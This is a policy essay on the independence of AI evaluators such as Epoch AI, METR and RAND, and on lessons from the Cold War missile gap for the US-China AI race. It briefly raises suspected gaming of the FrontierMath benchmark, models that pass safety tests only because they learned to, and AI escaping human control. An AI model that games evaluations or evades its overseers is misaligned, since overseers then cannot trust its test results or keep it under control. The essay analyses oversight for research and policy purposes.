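| Epoch AI | Epoch AI, with clients on paid work | Mostly public sources, but OpenAI owns one important set of test problems | Epoch AI, except for some consulting | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Some to AI start-ups |
| METR | METR, within what companies agree to show | AI companies, for its work inside them | METR, after the company's redactions | Many donors, but no AI company | AI companies try to hire them |
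| Anthropic's policy staff | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Government or other companies |

Anthropic's policy staff can ask colleagues about unreleased models, but the company decides what they tell anyone else. The four outside bodies can publish more freely but usually know less about these models.

### Money and access are different kinds of dependence

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the donations of $70,000 or more that the organization has received. Those from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, total about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with a stated amount total about $2.2 million. Coefficient Giving therefore supplied about 96 percent of the listed money, almost exactly the Air Force's share of RAND's outside funding when RAND began. The true share is lower because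 the list leaves out small gifts, the size of one grant, and client payments for commissioned work.

Epoch AI's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It prefers projects that it can publish and wants full editorial independence over them. It also invests part of its savings in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that they will pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. The shares are part of a diversified portfolio, so the conflict of interest is probably small, but a forecaster of AI progress could more easily defend its neutrality without them.

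METR, which tests AI models and assesses their developers, has stricter funding rules. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its donors include several foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income. AI companies do give METR a large amount of free model use, which would otherwise be expensive.

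Adding donors protects an organization's budget but does much less to protect its access to information. Suppose an evaluator has ten donors who give equal amounts, and three AI companies let it see their internal data. If one donor leaves, the evaluator loses 10 percent of its money and can look for a replacement. But if one company withdraws, the evaluator loses all its inside evidence about that company, which the other two cannot supply. RAND once got around a similar problem by finding a second agency with data on hydrogen bombs, but only Anthropic has its training records, unless a government obtains them.

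### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

RAND is large enough that one foundation's gifts make up only a small part of its income. The amounts below come from the funder's grant pages, except the last, which comes from a copy of the funder's database in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program and a research fund |
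| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same program, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and a research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training program and a research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, an effort to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

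The six gifts total $39.5 million. The $16 million given in 2023 was about 4 percent of RAND's revenue that year, which was roughly $400 million. At that share, RAND as a whole could lose the funder without much trouble, but its AI research could depend heavily on the gifts because AI researchers make up only a small part of the institution.

Canary, a joint effort between RAND and METR, also has other funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes support that both organizations received from a group of donors for evaluating AI. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations* puts METR's share at about $17 million, which would leave about $21 million for RAND.

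The first five gifts were for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes how he divided the largest of them. This discretion is fairly similar to the Air Force's old contract, which also let RAND choose its own studies, and it gives the donor little control over any single report. But Open Philanthropy had chosen Matheny to select the studies, and it wrote that it had been impressed by his earlier work in an intelligence research agency, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and in the White House. Open Philanthropy had also paid to start the Georgetown center, with a $55 million grant in 2019.

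In December 2023, *Politico* reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. *Politico* connected RAND's role to the more than $15 million RAND had received from Open Philanthropy that year. Critics in its coverage thought that Open Philanthropy's network exaggerated speculative catastrophes, distracted from harms AI was already causing, and favored rules that would suit the leading companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both 2023 gifts to RAND, was then on Anthropic's board.

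RAND confirmed that its staff had worked on the order. Its spokesman replied that RAND exists to research important subjects and share its findings with policymakers. That fairly describes RAND's work since 1946, and a government that wants rules for a new technology has to consult people who understand it. But the reply does not address the conflict of interest. RAND's old rule against manufacturing was meant to keep its advice separate from any company's sales, and a donor with a stake in an AI company creates a weaker form of the same conflict.

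There is no good evidence that the gifts changed RAND's advice. Matheny had worried about catastrophic risks from technology long before he joined RAND, so he would probably have supported similar rules without them. The money more likely affected how many people RAND could hire to work on such risks, and how many other views the White House heard. The influence did not last, because President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

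### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI's best-known conflict of interest involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, very difficult mathematics problems used to compare AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and Epoch AI kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. The public learned only in stages that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them.

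| Date | What Epoch AI disclosed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The benchmark, without OpenAI's name |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's support, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's ownership of the problems and its access to most of the solutions |

Earlier models had scored less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025), so o3's result attracted a lot of attention. In January, an Epoch AI contractor posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, complaining that contributors had not known who was paying. According to the post, contributors commonly believed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

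The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI did not tell contributors about OpenAI's sponsorship. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it could have told them an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it did not name OpenAI publicly. It had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain who owned the problems.

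The more serious concern was that OpenAI might have used the solutions to improve its score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the result accurately, but according to The Decoder he wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" without an independent test. For that test, Epoch AI was preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would never receive. A model that had learned the other answers should do noticeably worse on these.

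However, a set of 50 problems can detect only a large difference. Even without cheating, a model that scores 25 percent on the other 250 problems could easily score anywhere from 12 to 38 percent on the holdout set by chance. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10 percent. This lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had used a different version and probably more computing power, and the set of problems had changed too.

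Epoch AI had little choice of funders. Good problems are expensive to write, and it had approached several funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. It kept the right to test any company's models and publish the results. Its mistake was to let OpenAI control when it could name the company as its sponsor, since readers most needed to know about the sponsorship on the day OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start. It still works for OpenAI, and its funding page lists a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data for the company.

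### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. METR was already working there, and from August 12 to October 29 the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and test scores, including those of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself.

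METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

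METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. If the rate of progress doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It was much less certain about the 80 percent, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which is improvement from better methods instead of more computing power.

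The redactions have a plausible commercial reason and also a safety one, because publishing the details could speed up the whole industry. But only Anthropic and METR can judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR saw the evidence and had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. RAND's analysts were worse off after 1958, because they did not know that other agencies disputed the Air Force's missile figures.

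British members of Parliament asked for the full report. On December 4, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied the same day in a letter (2026) asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. His argument is strong because legislatures have long handled military secrets in confidence, though a committee of politicians would need technical help to learn much from the evidence.

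Access let METR correct the public record. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less sure and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May about an earlier report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

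These are good signs, like RAND's finding that the Navy's Polaris missile was better than Air Force bombers. They do not show what METR would do if a criticism were likely to end all its access. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work, which is more than RAND usually did about its staff's job prospects at the Pentagon.

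### The December plans for outside auditors

Outside audits of AI companies will soon become more common. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The plan implements a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

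The plan would make a real difference at companies that have shown outsiders little. An auditor who works with several companies could also notice when one omits a test the others run. A company that has to explain its safety practices to an outsider every year may also keep better records.

Under the AI plan, the companies will hire the auditors, so a company can presumably replace one it dislikes. Businesses also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires audits of public companies, accountants have detailed standards, and in the United States a separate board inspects the auditors. The AI plan has little of this so far. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

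Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's requirements for evaluators, who should be expert in testing frontier models and own no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and Accenture (a consulting firm). A large consulting firm can supply more people than METR, but it may also hope to sell other services to the company it evaluates, a conflict of interest that has caused serious trouble for accounting firms.

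Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few people and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Banks, by contrast, cannot dismiss their supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that hosts some of them. METR's autumn assessment supports the point about staffing, since it involved two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work.

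Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and the public would know less without the arrangement. But the criticism of METR's authority is correct, and the December plan does not by itself give any auditor the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check whether the cash in a bank account matches the books, but an AI auditor may have to decide whether a model behaved well in a test only because it had learned in training to pass such tests. Even independent auditors would disagree about that, and their disagreements would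 be useful only if other researchers could see the evidence.

### From research into government, and back

Researchers move into government in two main ways. Some take appointments. Matheny left the Georgetown center for the White House in 2021, before he joined RAND, and Ben Buchanan, who had also worked at the center, became Biden's special adviser on AI. Others take fellowships, in which a nonprofit recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them and pays them to work in a congressional office or federal agency for about a year. RAND's training program, which Open Philanthropy's gifts helped start, prepares people for technology policy work.

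In October 2023, two months before its article on RAND, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some worked in congressional offices that were helping to write AI legislation. Critics objected that a billionaire's money was paying for congressional staff, and that the fellows were likely to share their funder's concern with AI catastrophes.

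The case for fellowships is that Congress has few technical experts and cannot match what AI companies pay. Without fellows, a senator who wants to know how a model works may have to ask a lobbyist for the company that made it. Fellows also answer to the congressional office, which can ignore their advice or end the placement. Fellows with the same funder can still disagree. Epoch AI relied on the same grantmaker, yet in 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues left to found Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate all work as quickly as possible, which appalled many people who worry about AI catastrophes.

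The critics' point is stronger when applied to advisers as a group. Suppose the four people on a Senate committee's staff who understand AI all came through the same program. Each may be honest and well informed, but if they agree, the senators will probably see a consensus of experts, when the agreement may only reflect how the program selects people. The former RAND colleagues who advised McNamara could have given the same impression. Nobody seems to have compared the advice of AI fellows with that of similar staff from elsewhere, so the evidence for a common viewpoint is mostly that the fellows have funders and friends in common.

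People also leave government for AI companies, which can create conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. On July 31, 2026, officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic. According to the British science minister (McDonald, 2026), they agreed in August that he could keep the chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company. The news became public on September 2. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee on science, called this "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford decided to resign on September 6.

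Clifford's recusals might have worked for individual grants, but he would still have known the government's plans, and an agency that funds a lot of AI research would have had to exclude its chairman from many decisions. The rules used to identify this conflict applied to him because he still held a public post. An evaluator or think-tank researcher who hopes to join the same company next year may have an equally strong reason to please it, but often has only an employer's policy to follow.

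Governments could depend less on donated staff by hiring more of their own experts, as the Bell Report recommended in 1962. Britain's AI Security Institute does this in part by employing technical staff who test models directly. It also funds METR, so a government that wants several independent opinions about AI should check how many of its advisers it is already paying.

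## Whether the missile gap is a warning for the AI race

People who worry about AI sometimes use the missile gap to warn against racing China to build AGI. *Are you really in a race?* (2022) makes the fullest version of this argument, pairing the missile gap with the Manhattan Project. Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, posted it on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. His advice to check whether a rival is really racing is good, but the history supports it less clearly than he suggests. China's progress in AI is also real, unlike the large missile force that some Americans believed the Soviet Union had in 1961, so the harder questions are what China is trying to do and how much it would matter who came first.

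### Belfield's four premises

Belfield's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Capable, well-meaning people twice believed that they were racing a totalitarian rival to a decisive weapon.
2. They were wrong both times. Germany decided against a large atomic bomb program in June 1942, and the Soviet Union decided in 1958 against a large early force of ICBMs.
3. The main effect of the mistake was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner.
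4. AI experts could make the same mistake about AGI.

The first premise is true. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. But in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Franklin Roosevelt to support atomic research because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. RAND's analysts felt a similar urgency in the late 1950s.

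The second premise is true in hindsight, but the scientists could not have known it when they started. German chemists had been the first to split the uranium atom. According to Belfield, the German government held back because a bomb would take three or four years, the workers and materials were needed elsewhere, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that the reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody in Washington knew this in 1942. When a commenter accused Belfield of hindsight bias, he replied that the scientists had arguably been right to begin.

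An invented example shows how a sprint can be the right choice and still be a waste. Each number is the harm a country expects in that case, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival is sprinting | Rival is not sprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Country sprints | 40 | 30 |
| Country holds back | 100 | 0 |

If the country thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the rival is sprinting, its expected harm is 34 if it sprints and 40 if it holds back, so it should sprint. If good intelligence let it find out first, it would sprint only if the rival was sprinting, which would cut its expected harm by more than half, to 16. Without that intelligence, it should sprint only if it puts the chance above one in three. Belfield worried that AI experts might support a sprint when they gave a rival little more than a 10 percent chance of being first.

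The scientists' later behavior is harder to defend. In fall 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb program to deter and left the Manhattan Project. Belfield, following Ellsberg, writes that no other scientist resigned for this reason, and that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. Another commenter pointed out that the others at Los Alamos had access to the same information. The United States also kept building ICBMs after it learned the truth about the missile gap in 1961. A large program has staff, contractors and supporters in Congress, who remain after the original reason for it is gone.

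Belfield's third premise is plausible for the atomic bomb. He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because Congress would have been reluctant to spend 0.4 percent of national income on such a project in peacetime, and Soviet scientists relied heavily on stolen American work. The premise is much weaker for ICBMs, which he thinks arrived about five years early. A government panel had already concluded in 1954 that the United States could build one by 1960. Belfield's own timeline lists a failed American test in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet test, so the missile gap cannot have started the American program. It more likely affected how many missiles the United States built.

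Some of what Belfield feared in his fourth premise has already happened. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He wants the United States and its allies to have it first.

But most of the money has come from private investors, which Belfield did not expect. He imagined a government project costing about $84 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, more than three times as much. Investors mostly hope to make money and companies mostly want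 to beat each other, so proof that China was not racing would not stop them.

### Cases where the rival was ahead of the estimate

A commenter named Stefan objected that two stories cannot show a general tendency to overestimate rivals, especially since Belfield mentions cases on the other side only briefly. Belfield agreed and said he had not tried to find out which mistake was more common, though he hoped someone would. He wanted machine learning researchers to remember the two stories when they felt pressure to join a sprint, and to ask whether they were facing a similar case.

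That is a fair defense of a cautionary tale, but a person who remembers only these two stories will check for only one kind of mistake. The table lists some others.

| Belief | What was true | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb, 1942–44 | It had decided against a large program | Too high |
| The Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb | It took four years | Too low |
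| The Soviet Union would have hundreds more heavy bombers by about 1960 | It built far fewer | Too high |
| The Soviet Union would have well over a hundred ICBMs in 1961 | It had four launchers | Too high |
| American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, 1962–71 | The actual force was usually larger | Too low |
| The United States was still secretly developing biological weapons in the 1970s | It had ended its program | Too high |
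| The Soviet Union's own biological weapons program was fairly small | It was the largest in history | Too low |

The last two rows describe the same period. Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and Belfield thinks this was at least part of why the Soviets cheated. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet program and did not learn its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

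Some Cold War races were real. Leading American physicists opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Soviet physicists were already working on one. A government that always discounted warnings about its rivals would have avoided the missile gap mistake but been surprised by the Soviet atomic bomb. Belfield's question is still worth asking, as long as whoever asks it is equally willing to hear that the rival is ahead.

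### How far behind is China?

Claims that the United States has lost its lead in AI are not new. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk given after the Chinese company DeepSeek's early successes, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall said that China had "erased our lead". In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* made the same claim in response to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Either the first claim was wrong or the United States had recovered its lead in between.

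Researchers who measure the gap in time usually ask how long ago the best American models reached the level of today's Chinese models. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated four to seven months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and include most of the leading Chinese models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that this gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025.

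Others give a percentage, which sounds much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with an American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent.

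The two kinds of measurement can both be right, because a gap in percentage scores depends heavily on how hard the test is. CAISI uses a scale on which a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Suppose the weaker model solves half the tasks in a hard test, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91 percent. In an easy test, where the weaker model already solves 95 percent, the same advantage raises the score to only 99.5 percent. The same two models are therefore 41 percentage points apart on the hard test and less than five apart on the easy one. As models get better at a fixed test, the leader's advantage will appear to vanish even if the weaker country stays the same number of months behind.

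How Kimi K3 compares with American models also depends on the test. It beat the best public American models in a ranking of front-end coding, which covers the part of a program that users see. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. CAISI warned that its estimate of the model's hacking ability rested on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. If a model solves half of 41 tasks, chance alone could move its score 15 percentage points either way.

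The answer also depends on timing, because the gap is smallest just after a Chinese release and grows when an American company responds. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report written amid the excitement in July, in which Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying from American models.

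A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that the best Chinese models are four to nine months behind overall, closer in some kinds of coding and further behind in hacking. That range is wide, but a forecaster who chose the wrong end of it would be wrong by a factor of about two, whereas the intelligence agencies' 1960 estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong by a factor of at least 35. The 2026 estimate covers only released models, and companies in both countries may have stronger ones that outsiders cannot test.

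### What else people count

Models are only one part of the competition. Kahl and Mitre list five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The first is to build AGI, and the others include using AI in the armed forces, using it across the economy, and selling AI systems to other countries. They think the American lead is narrow in the first race and more precarious in the rest. The table combines their account with figures from Stanford's AI Index.

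| What people count | Evidence | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best released models | A gap of several months | United States |
| Notable new models | 50 American, 30 Chinese | United States |
| Advanced chips | American companies and their partners make most of them | United States |
| Leading research papers | 41 percent are Chinese | China |
| Industrial robots | China installs the most | China |
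| Military use | No comparable public figures | Unclear |

A politician can choose a row from this table to support almost any policy. The missile gap had a milder version of this problem, because by 1960 the United States had more bombers than the Soviet Union, although people believed it would soon have fewer missiles.

A claim about what China could do is also different from a claim about what it probably will do. In April 2026 the China analyst Kyle Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, science and government services, and are not trying to achieve AGI. If he is right, assuming that China will put all its computing power into a sprint for AGI repeats the mistake of calculating how many missiles a Soviet factory could make and assuming that it would make them.

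Chan's evidence is about declared policy, which can conceal other plans and can change faster than Soviet missile plans could. A factory takes years to build, but a company with a large data center can move its chips from serving customers to training a bigger model within weeks. Moonshot and DeepSeek also do not need a national plan for AGI to try to build it. Chan's testimony is therefore a good reason to doubt that a Chinese sprint is under way, but it does not show that one cannot begin.

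An American government considering a slowdown would need a different number. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American companies paused. China's progress comes partly from its own chips, data and researchers, and partly from the United States, through smuggled chips, spying, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

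Suppose China is seven months behind and keeps pace with the United States, but 40 percent of its speed depends on American work. If American companies stopped and China's speed did not change, China would catch up in seven months. But without new American models to learn from, it would move at 60 percent of that speed and need almost twelve months. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share that depends on American work, and it cannot be estimated from the benchmarks above.

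### Who benefits from each number

In 1960 the Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles. In AI, some interested parties want the gap to look larger and others smaller. American companies can cite a close Chinese rival when they ask for lighter regulation or faster permits for data centers. Moonshot wants customers to think its models are as good as American ones, and a Chinese state newspaper has an obvious reason to report that the country is catching up. On the other side, NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, announced an earlier test of DeepSeek's models with a statement that "American AI dominates" from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department promotes American technology abroad.

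Although these interests do not make the measurements false, they are a reason to prefer figures that several groups have reached separately. The estimates from CAISI, Epoch AI and the British institute agree fairly well. Any laboratory with enough computers can also check them by downloading Kimi K3 and testing it, whereas nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile.

### How much would it matter who came first?

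The AI competition between the United States and China is real. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades and says both countries have several organizations near the frontier. Chan reports that China's military and security agencies have long wanted to use AI for attack as well as defense. China also has a policy of moving civilian technology quickly into its armed forces, which Kahl and Mitre consider an advantage over the slow-moving Pentagon.

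General-purpose technology can change the balance of power without anyone building a new weapon. A paper from OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to let ships find their longitude. Merchants wanted it for trade, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. A country that used AI well in its factories and laboratories for twenty years might gain more than one that built the first AGI. Critics therefore cannot dismiss the whole competition by showing that China is not racing to build AGI.

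The most alarming claim is that the first country to build AGI will be able to dominate all the others. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House essay collection published by RAND. He argues that a country with nuclear weapons would still be extremely dangerous to invade or blackmail, because it would need to deliver only a few of them. A perfect missile defense would encourage the weaker side to smuggle bombs into cities or release them from underwater drones near ports. Fearon thinks AGI might help a country seize disputed territory, but would probably help defenders more, since attackers have to cross open ground.

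His argument is convincing on conquest. It does not cover slower economic gains or an AI system that escapes its makers' control, whichever country made it. He also sets aside an AI that could persuade almost anyone of anything, which he considers fanciful. But the belief that coming first would be decisive closely parallels an assumption RAND analysts made in the 1950s, that Soviet leaders would attack as soon as they were confident of destroying the American bombers. In both cases, a small lead is terrifying only if the other side could and would use it to win everything.

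If progress is speeding up, a lead of a given length becomes more valuable because it contains more progress. That would strengthen the case for caring about a seven-month gap, but it would not show that seven months is enough to make nuclear weapons useless.

### Two strategies borrowed from nuclear deterrence

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, no country would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt the model's training or, in the extreme case, bomb the data center.

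Supporters of MAIM can point out that governments already sabotage one another's weapons programs, so it partly describes what might happen anyway. Damaging a data center would also be far less terrible than a nuclear war, and a shared fear of sabotage could give both countries a reason to slow down.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, or that it would risk a major war to try. He also doesn't expect a clear moment to attack, because he thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps. Finally, he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which became fairly stable because neither side could destroy the other's forces in a first strike. MAIM works only if each side can destroy the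 other's AI-related targets.

The difficulty of knowing when to attack is probably the most serious of these problems. If each country has a 1 percent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other is about to build superintelligence, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake within five years is about 70 percent. The missile gap was this kind of mistake, and it lasted four years even though missiles are much easier to count than steps toward superintelligence, but nobody had promised to attack the Soviet Union if estimates of its missiles passed a certain number.

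RAND's alternative takes its name from a different idea in nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack, which means surviving it with enough force left to respond. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against whatever weapons a rival builds with AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

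Karl Mueller had already described the defensive part in the Perry World House volume. A country can intercept attacks, hide its facilities, strengthen them, or build spares. Wohlstetter's team considered much the same options for bomber bases. Mueller admits that the country pays most of the cost in advance, and that protecting some targets helps little if the attacker can pick another. Private companies own the data centers and may refuse slower or more expensive operations. Spreading out copies of a model would protect it from bombs, but would also give spies more places to steal it.

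An anonymous blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises the deeper objection that if AI can rapidly improve itself, a country that survives every attack might still fall too far behind to recover. The critic also doubts that China would see American preparations as defensive. The first point matters more, because Rideout depends on having time to respond. Mazarr's argument that AI progress will be gradual eases this concern, but it is a prediction, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes it somewhat less reassuring.

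| | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| How it prevents disaster | Each side threatens to sabotage a bid for dominance | Each side can survive an attack and adapt |
| What has to be true about AI | Rivals can recognize a dangerous project in time | A leader's advantage grows slowly enough for others to respond |
| What has to be true about attacks | They work and do not lead to a wider war | Defenders can withstand them at a bearable cost |
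| What happens if this is wrong | A country may start a war over a false alarm | A country may waste money or fall too far behind |

The two strategies also conflict, because MAIM requires data centers that the rival can damage, while Rideout involves protecting them. Mueller notes that a government could deliberately leave its AI industry vulnerable to reassure a rival, though this would be hard to do with such a large and mostly private industry.

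Rideout is a better choice than MAIM on present evidence. Protected data centers and reliable backups are useful against criminals, accidents and terrorists even if China never plans an attack, much as missile silos were useful whatever the exact number of Soviet ICBMs. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further and treats resilience as a way for a country to compete. MAIM is useful only if its assumptions about the rival are right, and is dangerous otherwise.

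### Where the comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them acknowledge large differences between the two, and some of these differences weaken Belfield's warning in particular.

Governments controlled nuclear weapons almost from the start, while private companies develop the most capable AI. Belfield hoped that scientists who learned the truth about a rival would refuse to take part in a sprint. When an engineer quits an AI company today, the company still has several domestic competitors, and they give it a more immediate reason to hurry than anything in China does.

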